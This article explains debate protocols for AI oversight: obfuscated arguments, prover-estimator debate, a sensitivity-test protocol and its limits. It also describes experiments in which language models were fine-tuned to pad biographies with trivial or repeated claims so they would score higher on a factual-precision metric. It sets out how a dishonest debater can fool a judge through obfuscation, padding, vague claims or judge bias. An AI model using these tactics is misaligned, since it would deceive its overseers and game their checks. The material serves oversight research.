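If the judge distrusts every long argument that needs all its parts to be true, an honest debater can't defend complicated truths, because honest arguments can have this form too. Suppose Alice is now honest and gives a correct argument with 1,024 leaves. Bob, who is dishonest, says that there must be a mistake but that he can't find it. Every leaf the judge checks is true. But almost every leaf of an obfuscated argument is true as well, so if the judge trusts arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, a dishonest Alice can defend falsehoods.

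The judge also can't insist that debaters argue the way they reached their conclusions. An expert may have used concepts that took years of experience to learn. To justify them to a layperson, she has to replace a short piece of reasoning with a long one, which may not follow the structure of her own thinking. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they can prove to that standard in a reasonable time, using steps a layperson can check.

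The rules against evasion, ambiguity and stalling don't help, because Alice can follow all of them:

| Rule | Why it doesn't help Bob |
|---|---|
| Alice must concede or challenge each objection | She challenges objections to individual parts, and is nearly always right |
| Bob may dispute whether the parts support the claim | They do: A and A ⇒ F together imply F |
| Bob may question a saved copy of Alice | The copy gives the same meaning as Alice and doesn't know where the flaw is |
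| Each side gets a fixed number of choices of branch | Bob gets all his choices but has to guess |
| Each claim may have only a few parts | Alice needs only two |

Alice breaks only one of the four conditions that recursive debate assumes, which is that the opponent can tell which part is false. The NEXP argument for cross-examination also depended on this condition, since Bob had to know which entry in Alice's enormous table was wrong.

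One reader suggested that Bob should start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was an obvious next step, but that Bob's reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. For example, he may have solved many physics problems and feel that Alice's approach makes this one messy, while another would be cleaner. He would have learned this from examples and may have no step-by-step argument for it.

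### Writing out the whole argument

If the argument is short enough, Bob can check every leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes out her whole argument and Bob points to one mistake. It avoids obfuscation because every step has to be one that a person could judge, and the model assumes that both debaters can predict that judgement. Bob can read 1,024 leaves and find the false one, but at a depth of forty there are about a trillion, too many for either debater to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2023 paper and leave open whether another model could handle longer arguments while keeping the honest debater's work manageable.

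An argument can be too long to be practical well before it reaches a trillion steps. An AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code worked, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a language model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model may reach an answer in only a few steps, but an argument that people could follow might be about as long as all of that data.

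### Asking for probabilities instead of a choice

In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to say which part is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop this requirement. Alice, the prover, splits the claim as before. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice then has to find something wrong with his estimates. In the version of the protocol that they corrected in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

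1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into *q* parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how the truth of one part affects the others.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each part true or false, and the aggregator computes a verdict on the claim from these marks. Alice gains the difference between the verdict and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she named, and loses it if it lies in the other.
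5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the last claim, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The rules make a commitment shift harder in the last step. The piece of evidence the judge reads comes from a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute.

In symbols, rounds count down from *d* to 0, and Alice's payment in round *k* is

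*s*(*v* − *p*) / ρᵏ

where *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim, and *v* is 1 if the verdict is true and 0 if it is false. Alice sets *s* to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number ρ, which is at least 1, measures how strongly a claim depends on its parts. Because *k* falls by one each round, the payments grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also receives a small opening reward, 1/ρ^(*d*+1), if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Whatever she gains in total, Bob loses.

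Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to code that a programmer submits as one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. Under the new rules, the reviewer doesn't have to find a bug and only needs to assign low probabilities to the claims about what the code does. The programmer then has to show that one of these probabilities is unreasonable.

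### What one hidden flaw earns

Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true only if all ten of its parts are true. Exactly one part is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to guess which part to challenge, so Alice wins nine times out of ten.

In prover–estimator debate, Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. If the part is true, the estimate was too low by only 0.1, or 1/*q*, and she gains 0.1 before scaling. If it is the false part, she loses 0.9. She picks a true part nine times out of ten, so on average she earns nothing.

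Splitting again doesn't help her. Bob thinks the part she picked has a 10% chance of being false. If she splits it into ten more parts with at most one flaw, he spreads the 10% over them and gives each a 99% chance of being true. His estimate for a true part is now off by only 0.01, or 1/*q*². The payments grow in later rounds, but her average is still zero as long as she can't tell which parts are false.

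Bob's estimates for the parts have to be consistent with his estimate for the original claim. Suppose he first gave the original claim no chance of being true, then gave each part a 90% chance independently of the others. In a random draw, all ten parts would be true 35% of the time. Alice could say that his opening probability was too low and gain 0.35 on average. Bob avoids this by saying that exactly one of the ten is false. He gives the first part a 90% chance, the second an 89% chance if the first is true, and so on, until the tenth has no chance if the first nine are true. Every draw then contains one false part, and the verdict always matches his opening estimate.

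The first preprint had an error here. When Alice picked a part, the next round tested Bob's conditional probability for it, given the values drawn for the earlier parts. Suppose the draw marks the first nine parts true. Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is then zero, although in reality it has a 90% chance of being true. Alice could pick the tenth part, say "too low" and expect to gain 0.9, even though Bob's estimates were reasonable. The corrected protocol uses Bob's marginal probability, which is how likely he thinks the part is to be true regardless of the values drawn for the others. For the tenth part this is 90%, so Alice again gains nothing on average.

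### Why an honest splitter needs a stable argument

A dishonest Bob can misuse the same estimates. Suppose all ten parts are true, and Bob says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the claim but only 0.1 off on each part, so an honest Alice can't show that he has made a large mistake about any of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that a claim not depend too heavily on small errors in its parts. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each part is within ε of the correct answer, the probability of a wrong verdict on the whole is at most ρε. If all ten parts must be true, errors of 0.1 can produce a wrong verdict every time, so ρ is 10. In general, when a true claim needs all *q* of its parts to be true, ρ is *q*. It can be much smaller when the parts are separate pieces of evidence and the claim would survive the failure of some of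 them, as under a majority vote. (Li and colleagues have since built their own protocol on the same quantity, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity.)

Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie. Suppose ρ is 2 and Bob assigns probability 0 to a true claim, an error of 1. If his estimates for the parts are consistent with that, he must be off by at least 0.5 on one of them. Alice picks that part, and the payments in the next round are twice as large, so the smaller error costs him as much as the larger one would have. He can spread the error again, but the payments double again. Eventually he gives an honest estimate that contradicts an earlier one, or a person judges the last claim, and Alice receives the payment.

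The proof adds up what Bob gains and loses in this way. If his first estimate is off by *e*, the most he can gain overall from lying is

*e*(1/ρ^(*d*+1) − 1/ρᵈ)

This is negative whenever ρ > 1, so Bob does best by telling the truth when Alice is honest and has a stable argument.

### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem is about an honest Alice. It assumes that she knows the correct answer to the original question and to every part she offers, and that her decompositions are ρ-stable. Her average payoff is then at least

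1/ρ^(*d*+1)

however much computing power Bob has. If these conditions each hold for all but a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers all but at most 2γ of them.

The soundness theorem is about any Alice, honest or not, and does not need stability. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff below

Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where the average is over the questions and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more work. With three rounds and a ρ of 2, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625 on a suitable question. If she is right about only 70% of questions, Bob can hold her to about 0.044 plus η. She does better by being honest, provided that η is small enough.

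Together these imply that Alice is nearly always right at equilibrium. If at most a fraction ε of questions lack parts that she can answer, and at most a fraction ε lack a stable decomposition, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of all questions wrongly. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Bob's best response may change completely when Alice's strategy changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

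The guarantee also holds only on average, so Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular question, as long as she does better over the whole set by being honest. Li and colleagues consider both this and Bob's dependence on Alice's strategy weaknesses of the protocol.

### How expensive Bob's estimates are

Bob can't look up the right probabilities, and for an obfuscated argument he can't work out which parts are true. The soundness proof requires only estimates that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. To construct them, it starts by treating every combination of true and false parts as equally likely. If Alice could run a test that distinguishes Bob's estimates from the correct answers, the construction adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so Alice can't predict the direction of Bob's errors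 well enough to exploit them.

Nobody can carry out this construction, because every adjustment uses the correct answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him in some other way.

The size of this Bob is at most on the order of

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

where *n* is the length of the question. Each step of his strategy may also consult Alice's, so the theorem measures his work relative to hers. The exponential term comes from giving a probability to every combination of true and false parts, and there are 2^*q* combinations. Each extra part makes this term eight times as large:

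| Parts per round | 2^(3*q*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1.1 billion |
| 20 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The theorem therefore treats *q* as a small constant. This protocol needs a well-formedness rule that allows only a few parts, to keep Bob's computation manageable, though such a rule does not stop obfuscation by itself. But an honest Alice may want more parts, because a claim with many separate pieces of evidence depends less on each of them. The formula is an upper limit on the computation Bob needs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether he could manage with much less.

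Longer debates also require more work. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of ρ with every round, and η must shrink with it to keep honesty worthwhile. Since Bob's work grows with 1/η², each added round multiplies that part of the work by ρ².

The proof also assumes that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. If she knew that the seventh of her ten parts was false, and Bob gave it a 90% chance of being true, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9, earning a reward for a flaw in her own argument. When a reader raised this case, Irving replied that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with access to each other's reasoning or context. He accepted that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

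### Which arguments remain out of reach

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She thought the paper's title was a bit misleading and said the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The protocol's stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

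She was commenting on the first version, which had a stricter condition: ρ could be at most 1/2, so errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. If Bob thought each part was 90% likely, he had to think the whole claim was about 95% likely. The corrected version lets errors grow but lowers Alice's reward. For an honest argument as large as the logic example, with two parts a round for ten rounds, all of which must be true, ρ is 2 and Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048. Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's payoff close to zero, but telling the two payoffs apart would take a very large number of debates, much as guessing branches at random would. Random guessing catches a flaw about once in *q*ᵈ debates, while prover–estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about ρᵈ. When every part must be true, *q* and ρ are the same, so the protocol needs about as many debates as random guessing.

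Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why the result should not change people's views, since obfuscation now threatened only completeness. Under the new protocol, a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, even an unstable one. Barnes answered that a judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she saw in the 2020 problem was rejecting dishonest arguments without also rejecting honest ones that look the same.

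Irving agreed with her overall assessment. He said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build question sets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because most later studies had been too small to detect the problem. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving also say the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Their paper with Piliouras suggests that arguments might fall into two groups. Debaters could give mathematical claims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use prover–estimator debate for scientific claims that rest on many noisy observations.

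The two groups may leave a lot out. A complicated argument about physics or law can depend on every step even if a computer can't check it. Barnes mentioned translation as a counterexample, because a model might learn to translate a language without having compact evidence that a person could use to check the result. But she thought such cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She was no longer sure her recipe for obfuscated arguments would work for every claim.

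Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any claim with enough independent support has a stable argument, but the protocol doesn't check whether the support is independent. If Alice cites ten studies that all used the same faulty data, they may look like ten separate chances to be right even though they will all fail together. Stability is normally needed only to make the protocol useful, but if the debaters get it by combining evidence in this way, the safety guarantee also depends on the evidence being independent.

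Barnes saw another possible way forward in a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would recognise any flaw in an argument. They would probably spot a false lemma in the proof that a primality test works, but not a false claim about where a number's factors lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had already explored a test of this kind in 2024. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the result. If the copy says an interval contains no factor when Bob knows it does, he can dispute that claim and win. If the copy says it doesn't know, this suggests that Alice couldn't have known the answers in her original argument either.

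Bob can set this trap because multiplying primes is easy and recovering them is hard. He can't do the same with some other problems, such as the proof-of-work puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, in which a player searches for an input whose hash has a required form. Preparing such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving it. The test also works only if Bob's invented problem is about as hard as Alice's and looks the same to her copy, and the 2024 post found no general way to ensure either.

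## Limiting how much may hang on one part: the sensitivity test of October 2026

If neither debater can tell which part of an argument is false, the rules can limit how much depends on any one part. Li and colleagues proposed such a protocol in October 2026. Alice loses if a small hidden error in the parts of her argument could overturn her claim. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities he works out from the structure of her argument. He doesn't need to know which part is false and, unlike in prover–estimator debate, he doesn't need to estimate how likely each part is to be true.

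### The protocol, round by round

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a depth budget *d* and a sensitivity limit ρ. Alice answers the original question with yes or no. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* parts and says whether each one is true or false.
2. The aggregator accepts or rejects the split. If it accepts, it computes a verdict on the claim from Alice's answers.
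3. Bob calculates how sensitive that verdict is to errors in her answers.
4. Bob draws one part at random. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she has just given for it.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice wins if the judgement matches her answer. She loses earlier if the aggregator rejects the parts she offers (the well-formedness rule) or if her answers for the parts don't produce the answer she gave for the whole claim (the commitment rule). She also loses at once if the verdict's sensitivity is above ρ.

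Checking for inconsistency or excessive sensitivity takes only calculation from what Alice has written, so a dishonest Bob can't win by falsely accusing her of either. Deciding whether a decomposition is valid takes more judgment, though Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify its validity.

### Measuring sensitivity

The measure, fractional block sensitivity, comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. A set of Alice's answers to the parts is a sensitive set, or "block", if reversing those answers changes the verdict.

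The simplest measure counts the single answers that would change the verdict if reversed. *Monte Carlo to Las Vegas for Recursively Composed Functions* (2026) presents it alongside two others. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive sets that share no part. Fractional block sensitivity lets the sets overlap, but gives each a weight and limits the total weight on any one part.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim, and the aggregator is a majority vote. No single study could change the result, so the simplest measure is zero. Overturning the majority requires flipping 17 studies, which would leave her with 49. Only three separate groups of 17 fit into 66, so the block sensitivity is three. The fractional version is 66/17, or about 3.9.

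In symbols, let *S* be the collection of sensitive sets, and let *w*_B be the weight on a set *B*. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible value of

Σ *w*_B, summed over every *B* in *S*

where no weight is negative and, for each part *i*, the weights of all the sets containing *i* add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under limits that are themselves sums.

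Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on parts instead of sets. It looks for the smallest possible value of

Σ *t*_i, summed over every part *i*

where no weight is negative and the weights of the parts in each sensitive set add up to at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing sensitive sets and hitting them. They always have the same answer.

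The two programs also describe a game of hiding and searching. If Alice spreads errors that overturn the verdict as thinly as she can, the packing program gives her best way to hide them. The hitting program gives Bob his best search. He draws part *i* with probability

*p*_i = *t*_i / Σ *t*_j

Bob need not pick each part with equal probability. Suppose a drug works if the doses were right and at least two of three trials succeeded, and Alice says that all four parts are true. An error about the doses would overturn her verdict by itself, but it would take errors about two trials to do the same. The dual gives the doses a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of ½, so the sensitivity is 2.5. Bob therefore picks the doses 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If the doses were wrong, or if two trials failed, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false part. With equal odds, he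 would find an error about the doses only 25% of the time.

The program can be too large to write out, since 99 parts have about 6 × 10²⁹ possible subsets. The protocol therefore needs a simple aggregator. For a majority of 99 parts, symmetry gives a short formula. If Alice says that *m* ≥ 50 parts are true, the sensitivity is *m*/(*m* − 49).

| Aggregator | Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false answer if her verdict is wrong |
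|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | All 99 true | 1.98 | 51% |
| Majority of 99 | 66 true | 3.88 | 26% |
| Majority of 99 | 55 true | 9.17 | 11% |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | 50 | 2% |
| All *q* must be true | All *q* true | *q* | 1/*q* |
| All *q* must be true | At least one false | 1 | 100% |

Li and colleagues give the two-thirds majority a sensitivity of 4, which is exact when the number of studies is very large. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the two thirds that Alice counts on, must then be wrong to overturn the majority. With a limit of 4, she needs at least 66 of the 99 studies.

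The last row shows that a long argument is much easier to attack than to defend. If Alice says that a proof fails because step 6 is wrong, her verdict depends on one answer, and Bob knows exactly where to look. If she says that all 64 steps are right, the sensitivity is 64.

### Why a random draw catches a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but she has passed all the checks. The aggregator would return the correct verdict if she had answered every part correctly, so correcting her wrong answers would reverse the verdict. The parts she got wrong therefore form a sensitive set. Their weights in the dual add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

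Alice now has to defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After *d* rounds, the chance that Bob has followed the error all the way to the judge, or that Alice has already broken a rule, is at least

ρ^(−*d*)

Bob only needs odds that work against every set of errors Alice could be hiding, so he never has to know which answers are wrong. The protocol therefore doesn't require the opponent to know which part of an argument is false, a condition that obfuscated arguments break.

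When ρ^(−*d*) is well below 1, the debate has to run about 3ρ^*d* times for a 95% chance of catching a lie. An honest Alice who knows all the answers never loses, so one lost run is enough to reject her claim.

That last step is fragile in practice. In the theory, a leaf claim is true if the person judging it would say so, and an honest Alice always predicts this correctly. If she mispredicted one leaf judgement in a hundred, she would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. The judge could instead look at how often she loses, but telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one this way would take far more than 191 runs if a lie has only a 1 in 64 chance of being exposed in each run. A dishonest Alice would then lose about 2.5% of the runs, compared with 1% for an honest one.

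### What happens to padding

Li and colleagues' definitions determine how the protocol treats padding, though they don't discuss it. If the aggregator ignores a part, reversing the answer to that part never changes a verdict. Any weight on it would be wasted, so the dual gives it zero and Bob never draws it. Alice can therefore add fifty such parts to an argument without reducing Bob's chance of finding the false one.

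Trivial parts do raise the sensitivity if the aggregator counts them. When Alice added "7 is odd" and 49 other truths to the two halves of her calculation, all 52 parts had to be true. Each one could overturn the verdict by itself, so each gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 52. Under a limit of 4 she loses immediately, although nobody has shown that any part is false or irrelevant. An honest debater who spells out a few obvious steps loses in the same way, because the test counts every answer the verdict needs, however certain it is.

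Padding a majority vote is more dangerous, because it lowers the sensitivity. Suppose Alice's claim is false because only 49 of 99 studies support it. She adds 51 trivial truths, such as "the first study has a title", and proposes a majority vote over all 150 parts. She can truthfully say that 100 are true. Overturning that majority takes 25 errors, so the sensitivity is exactly 4. Alice passes the sensitivity test, and Bob can't catch her in a lie because her count is correct.

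The only protection here is the rule against invalid decompositions. It requires an aggregator to return the correct verdict whenever the answers to the parts are correct. This aggregator doesn't, so the rule should exclude the list. In a debate about real studies, someone has to notice that the titles aren't evidence. That is easy in this example, but weak or barely relevant studies would have the same effect and be much harder to exclude.

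### Sixty-four parts in six levels

Alice can also pass a low limit by splitting a long argument in stages. Suppose her claim needs 64 parts to be true and exactly one is false. If she offers them all at once, the sensitivity is 64. If she instead offers two groups of 32, then splits one of those into two groups of 16, and so on, the sensitivity is 2 in every round. After six rounds, one of the 64 parts remains.

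A limit of 2 therefore admits an argument that looks as if it should fail. Bob has a one in two chance of choosing the correct half each time, so a single run may catch the lie with a probability of only 1/64. A 95% chance takes 191 runs. The number that matters is the sensitivity limit raised to the power of the depth budget, and grouping the parts differently doesn't change it:

| Argument | Sensitivity in each round | Rounds | Leaf claims | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
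|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 parts at once, all needed | 64 | 1 | 64 | 191 |
| Four parts a round, all needed | 4 | 3 | 64 | 191 |
| Two parts a round, all needed | 2 | 6 | 64 | 191 |
| 99 parts a round, 66 called true, majority decides | 3.88 | 3 | 970,299 | At most 191 |

The protocol saves work on the tree in the bottom row. This tree has nearly a million leaves but needs no more runs than a conjunction of 64 parts, because a liar has to answer at least 17 parts wrongly in each round. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could cut the number of human judgements for such a tree to one, but the debaters would still have to work through all its leaves.

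The protocol saves the judge no work on the conjunction. Each run ends with one human judgement, so the judge makes up to 191 judgements about an argument with 64 leaves. Reading all 64 leaves would take fewer judgements and would be certain to find the error. The obfuscated arguments of 2020 have the same form. With 1,024 leaves in ten levels of pairs, they satisfy a limit of 2, but catching the false leaf with 95% confidence takes about 3,070 runs.

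These figures assume that Bob has no idea where the error is. An honest Alice wins whichever part he picks, so the rules could safely let him use whatever he knows. If he chose the half containing the error 80% of the time, he would reach the false part in 26% of runs, and ten runs would be enough.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the work that any checker of the same kind must do. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, both can see the whole tree of claims, and they can ask Alice anything. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, they must still put about ρ^*d* questions to human judgement.

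The proof compares a world where Alice's claim is true with one where a few leaf claims have different answers and her claim is false. Suppose the checker asks about 32 of the 64 leaves in a conjunction. It asks about a leaf half the time on average, so there is some leaf it asks about at most half the time. If the two worlds differ only at that leaf, the checker sees the same answers in both at least half the time. For other aggregators, the proof uses a sensitive set instead of a single leaf.

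If the checker asks *m* questions, its chance of accepting the claim can differ between the two worlds by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right at least 95% of the time in both worlds, it needs at least 0.9ρ^*d* questions. For the 64-part conjunction, that is 58 questions, compared with the protocol's 191 runs. A better protocol could therefore reduce the work by a constant factor but not change how it grows.

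The bound requires every leaf to contain a different question. If all 64 leaves contained the same question, one answer would settle them all. The bound also applies to only one tree at a time, so if Alice can find a less sensitive argument for the same claim, she can reduce the work required.

The most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, meaning the checker can ask a person questions but can't examine the process that produces the answers. Older results in complexity theory show that a checker can do much better when it knows the formula behind the answers, because it can rewrite the formula as a polynomial and test the polynomial at random points. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to work for people, since it would require something like reading the code of human judgement.

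The same obstacle arises without a second debater. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no short proof can certify all computations that consult a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but fixed. This holds even if the checker may question the prover and only has to resist provers with limited computing power. The informal reason, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), is that if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the checker has to verify every answer.

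Chen and colleagues then give a protocol for computations whose result doesn't depend on every answer. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes the result. A single AI system runs the whole computation, records each question it would put to a person, with the answer, and commits to the list with a hash. It then proves cryptographically that these answers lead to the claimed result. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a person about each. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that every sampled answer is correct is at most 14%. For an ε of 5%, the checker needs 40 judgements, however long the computation is.

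This method needs no honest opponent. Chen and colleagues count that as an advantage, because debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. But the method needs a complete program for the task, fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues' Alice can decide how to break the task down as she goes. It also samples all answers equally, so it can't sample the doses in the drug example more often.

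Chen and colleagues have a second method that needs only one query, for black boxes whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point nearly always exposes a false one. A database can be converted into this form, but a person can't, because the random point usually doesn't correspond to any question a person could understand.

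### Compared with prover–estimator debate

The sensitivity limit is equivalent to the stability that prover–estimator debate already requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. The new protocol therefore covers the same arguments, and it gives stronger guarantees.

One improvement is that the guarantee holds in the worst case, not just on average over a set of questions. Every false answer to every question has at least a ρ^(−*d*) chance of losing.

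Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so neither debater has to know what the other will do to play well. Alice wins every run by answering correctly and using a decomposition within the limit, and Bob can calculate his odds from what she writes. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each side has a dominant strategy, but they report no training experiments.

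Training can still reward honesty only slightly more than dishonesty. With the 64-part conjunction, an honest Alice wins every run and a dishonest one wins up to 63 out of 64. Prover–estimator debate has the same weakness.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof refers to the parts that Alice answered wrongly, so every part must have a definite right answer. Vague claims don't have one, and the protocol has no defence against them. When Alice split her false count of primes into "three between 0 and 5" and "two between 5 and 10", she called both parts true. The sensitivity is 2, so Bob should have at least an even chance of picking a false part. But once he has drawn a part, she can choose a meaning of "between" that makes it true, so his chance falls to zero. This doesn't break the commitment rule, because her verdicts stay the same.

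Much also depends on the agreed aggregator, which could reject the prime example because the intervals overlap, or two "roughly right" halves because they don't imply an exact total. It has to prevent stalling too. If Alice offers a single part that restates the claim, her answers are consistent and the sensitivity is 1, so she passes both calculated checks and uses up a round. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that a person can directly judge whatever remains after *d* rounds. A debate in ordinary language would need a separate rule that every part be easier to judge than the claim it supports.

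A person can also be wrong in a predictable direction. A reader of the prover–estimator announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if judges always found claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the claims, so she could word them to exploit that bias. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of doing a large computation made of human judgements, and that the full computation has to be safe in the first place. The sensitivity test has the same requirement, because it treats whatever people say about the leaves as the truth.

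### The cost to honest arguments

An honest Alice can lose with a true claim when the evidence is closely balanced. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 studies support it. If she reports this, the sensitivity is 50, and she loses under a limit of 4. She could pass by falsely counting 16 more studies, giving Bob a 24% chance of picking a false one. If only 49 studies supported the claim, it would be false, and she would have to add 17, raising his chance to 26%. If the studies are leaf claims, eleven runs would expose either exaggeration with at least 95% probability. The protocol rejects the true claim along with the false one because random checks can hardly distinguish them.

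Li and colleagues think this is reasonable. They say we should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and would collapse if one piece of evidence changed. Even if people judged each of 64 necessary steps correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, they would get all 64 right only 53% of the time.

That reasoning is much less convincing when the steps are precise, as in a mathematical proof or an argument that a program never deletes a file it shouldn't. A computer can check such steps instead, but only if the debaters can write them in a formal language.

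Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but it doesn't make a long conjunction less sensitive. Suppose nine people judge each of the 64 steps. Five changed answers out of 576, or 0.9%, can now overturn the result, compared with one in 64, or 1.6%, when one person judges each step. A second complete proof doesn't help either. If the claim is true when either of two 64-step proofs is sound, a liar has to hide one error in each, and Bob's chance of finding one is 2/128, which is still 1/64. An argument passes with little work only if many of its parts would have to be wrong at once for it to fail.

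Extra evidence also helps less when its errors are related. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum note, calculates how much less for an earlier version of prover–estimator debate. If the errors in every two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.01, no number of pieces is worth more than 100 independent ones. The sensitivity test handles some shared errors well, because ten studies that are wrong together give Bob ten false answers to find. It can't help if the judge makes the same mistake and accepts all ten.

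Commenting on prover–estimator debate in 2025, Barnes said that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that a debater can trade some of one for the other. Barnes thinks the important thing is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. Li and colleagues give that rate as ρ^(−*d*) per run, but how large it would be for the honest arguments people need is an empirical question.

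Pfau suggested a way to begin measuring it. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of one theorem and argue about whether the proof uses a second theorem. The judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's approach was the natural one. Pfau thought it unclear what would count as independent evidence for that judgement.

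## Adding trivial parts: rewards that count claims or reasoning steps

The sensitivity test relies on the aggregator to keep irrelevant parts out of an argument. How much that matters depends on whether trained models would add such parts. Most of the evidence comes from experiments outside debate, in which researchers trained language models on rewards that add up or average scores for the parts of an answer. The parts are factual claims in some experiments and reasoning steps in others. An automatic checker scores them, and no opponent argues back.

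### Scores that count true claims

Researchers often measure the accuracy of a long text with a program that splits it into small claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that the source supports. FActScore, a 2023 measure, applies this method to biographies.

A writer can raise the percentage of true claims in a text without knowing anything more about the subject. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and 10 are true, or 50%. Adding 20 true statements such as "she is a person" and "she exists" raises the score to 75%, although all 10 errors remain.

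Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, taught two models to do this. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious facts and a few that repeated easy facts in different words. They then had Mistral 7B, a small language model, produce more of each kind, and fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. They scored the biographies with FActScore alone and with Core, their filter for obvious and repeated claims:

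| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 did badly at repetition because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. Obvious facts can be stated without any information about the person, and they raised GPT-2's score well above that of Mistral's ordinary biographies. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the true claims in ordinary biographies false, then added sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core.

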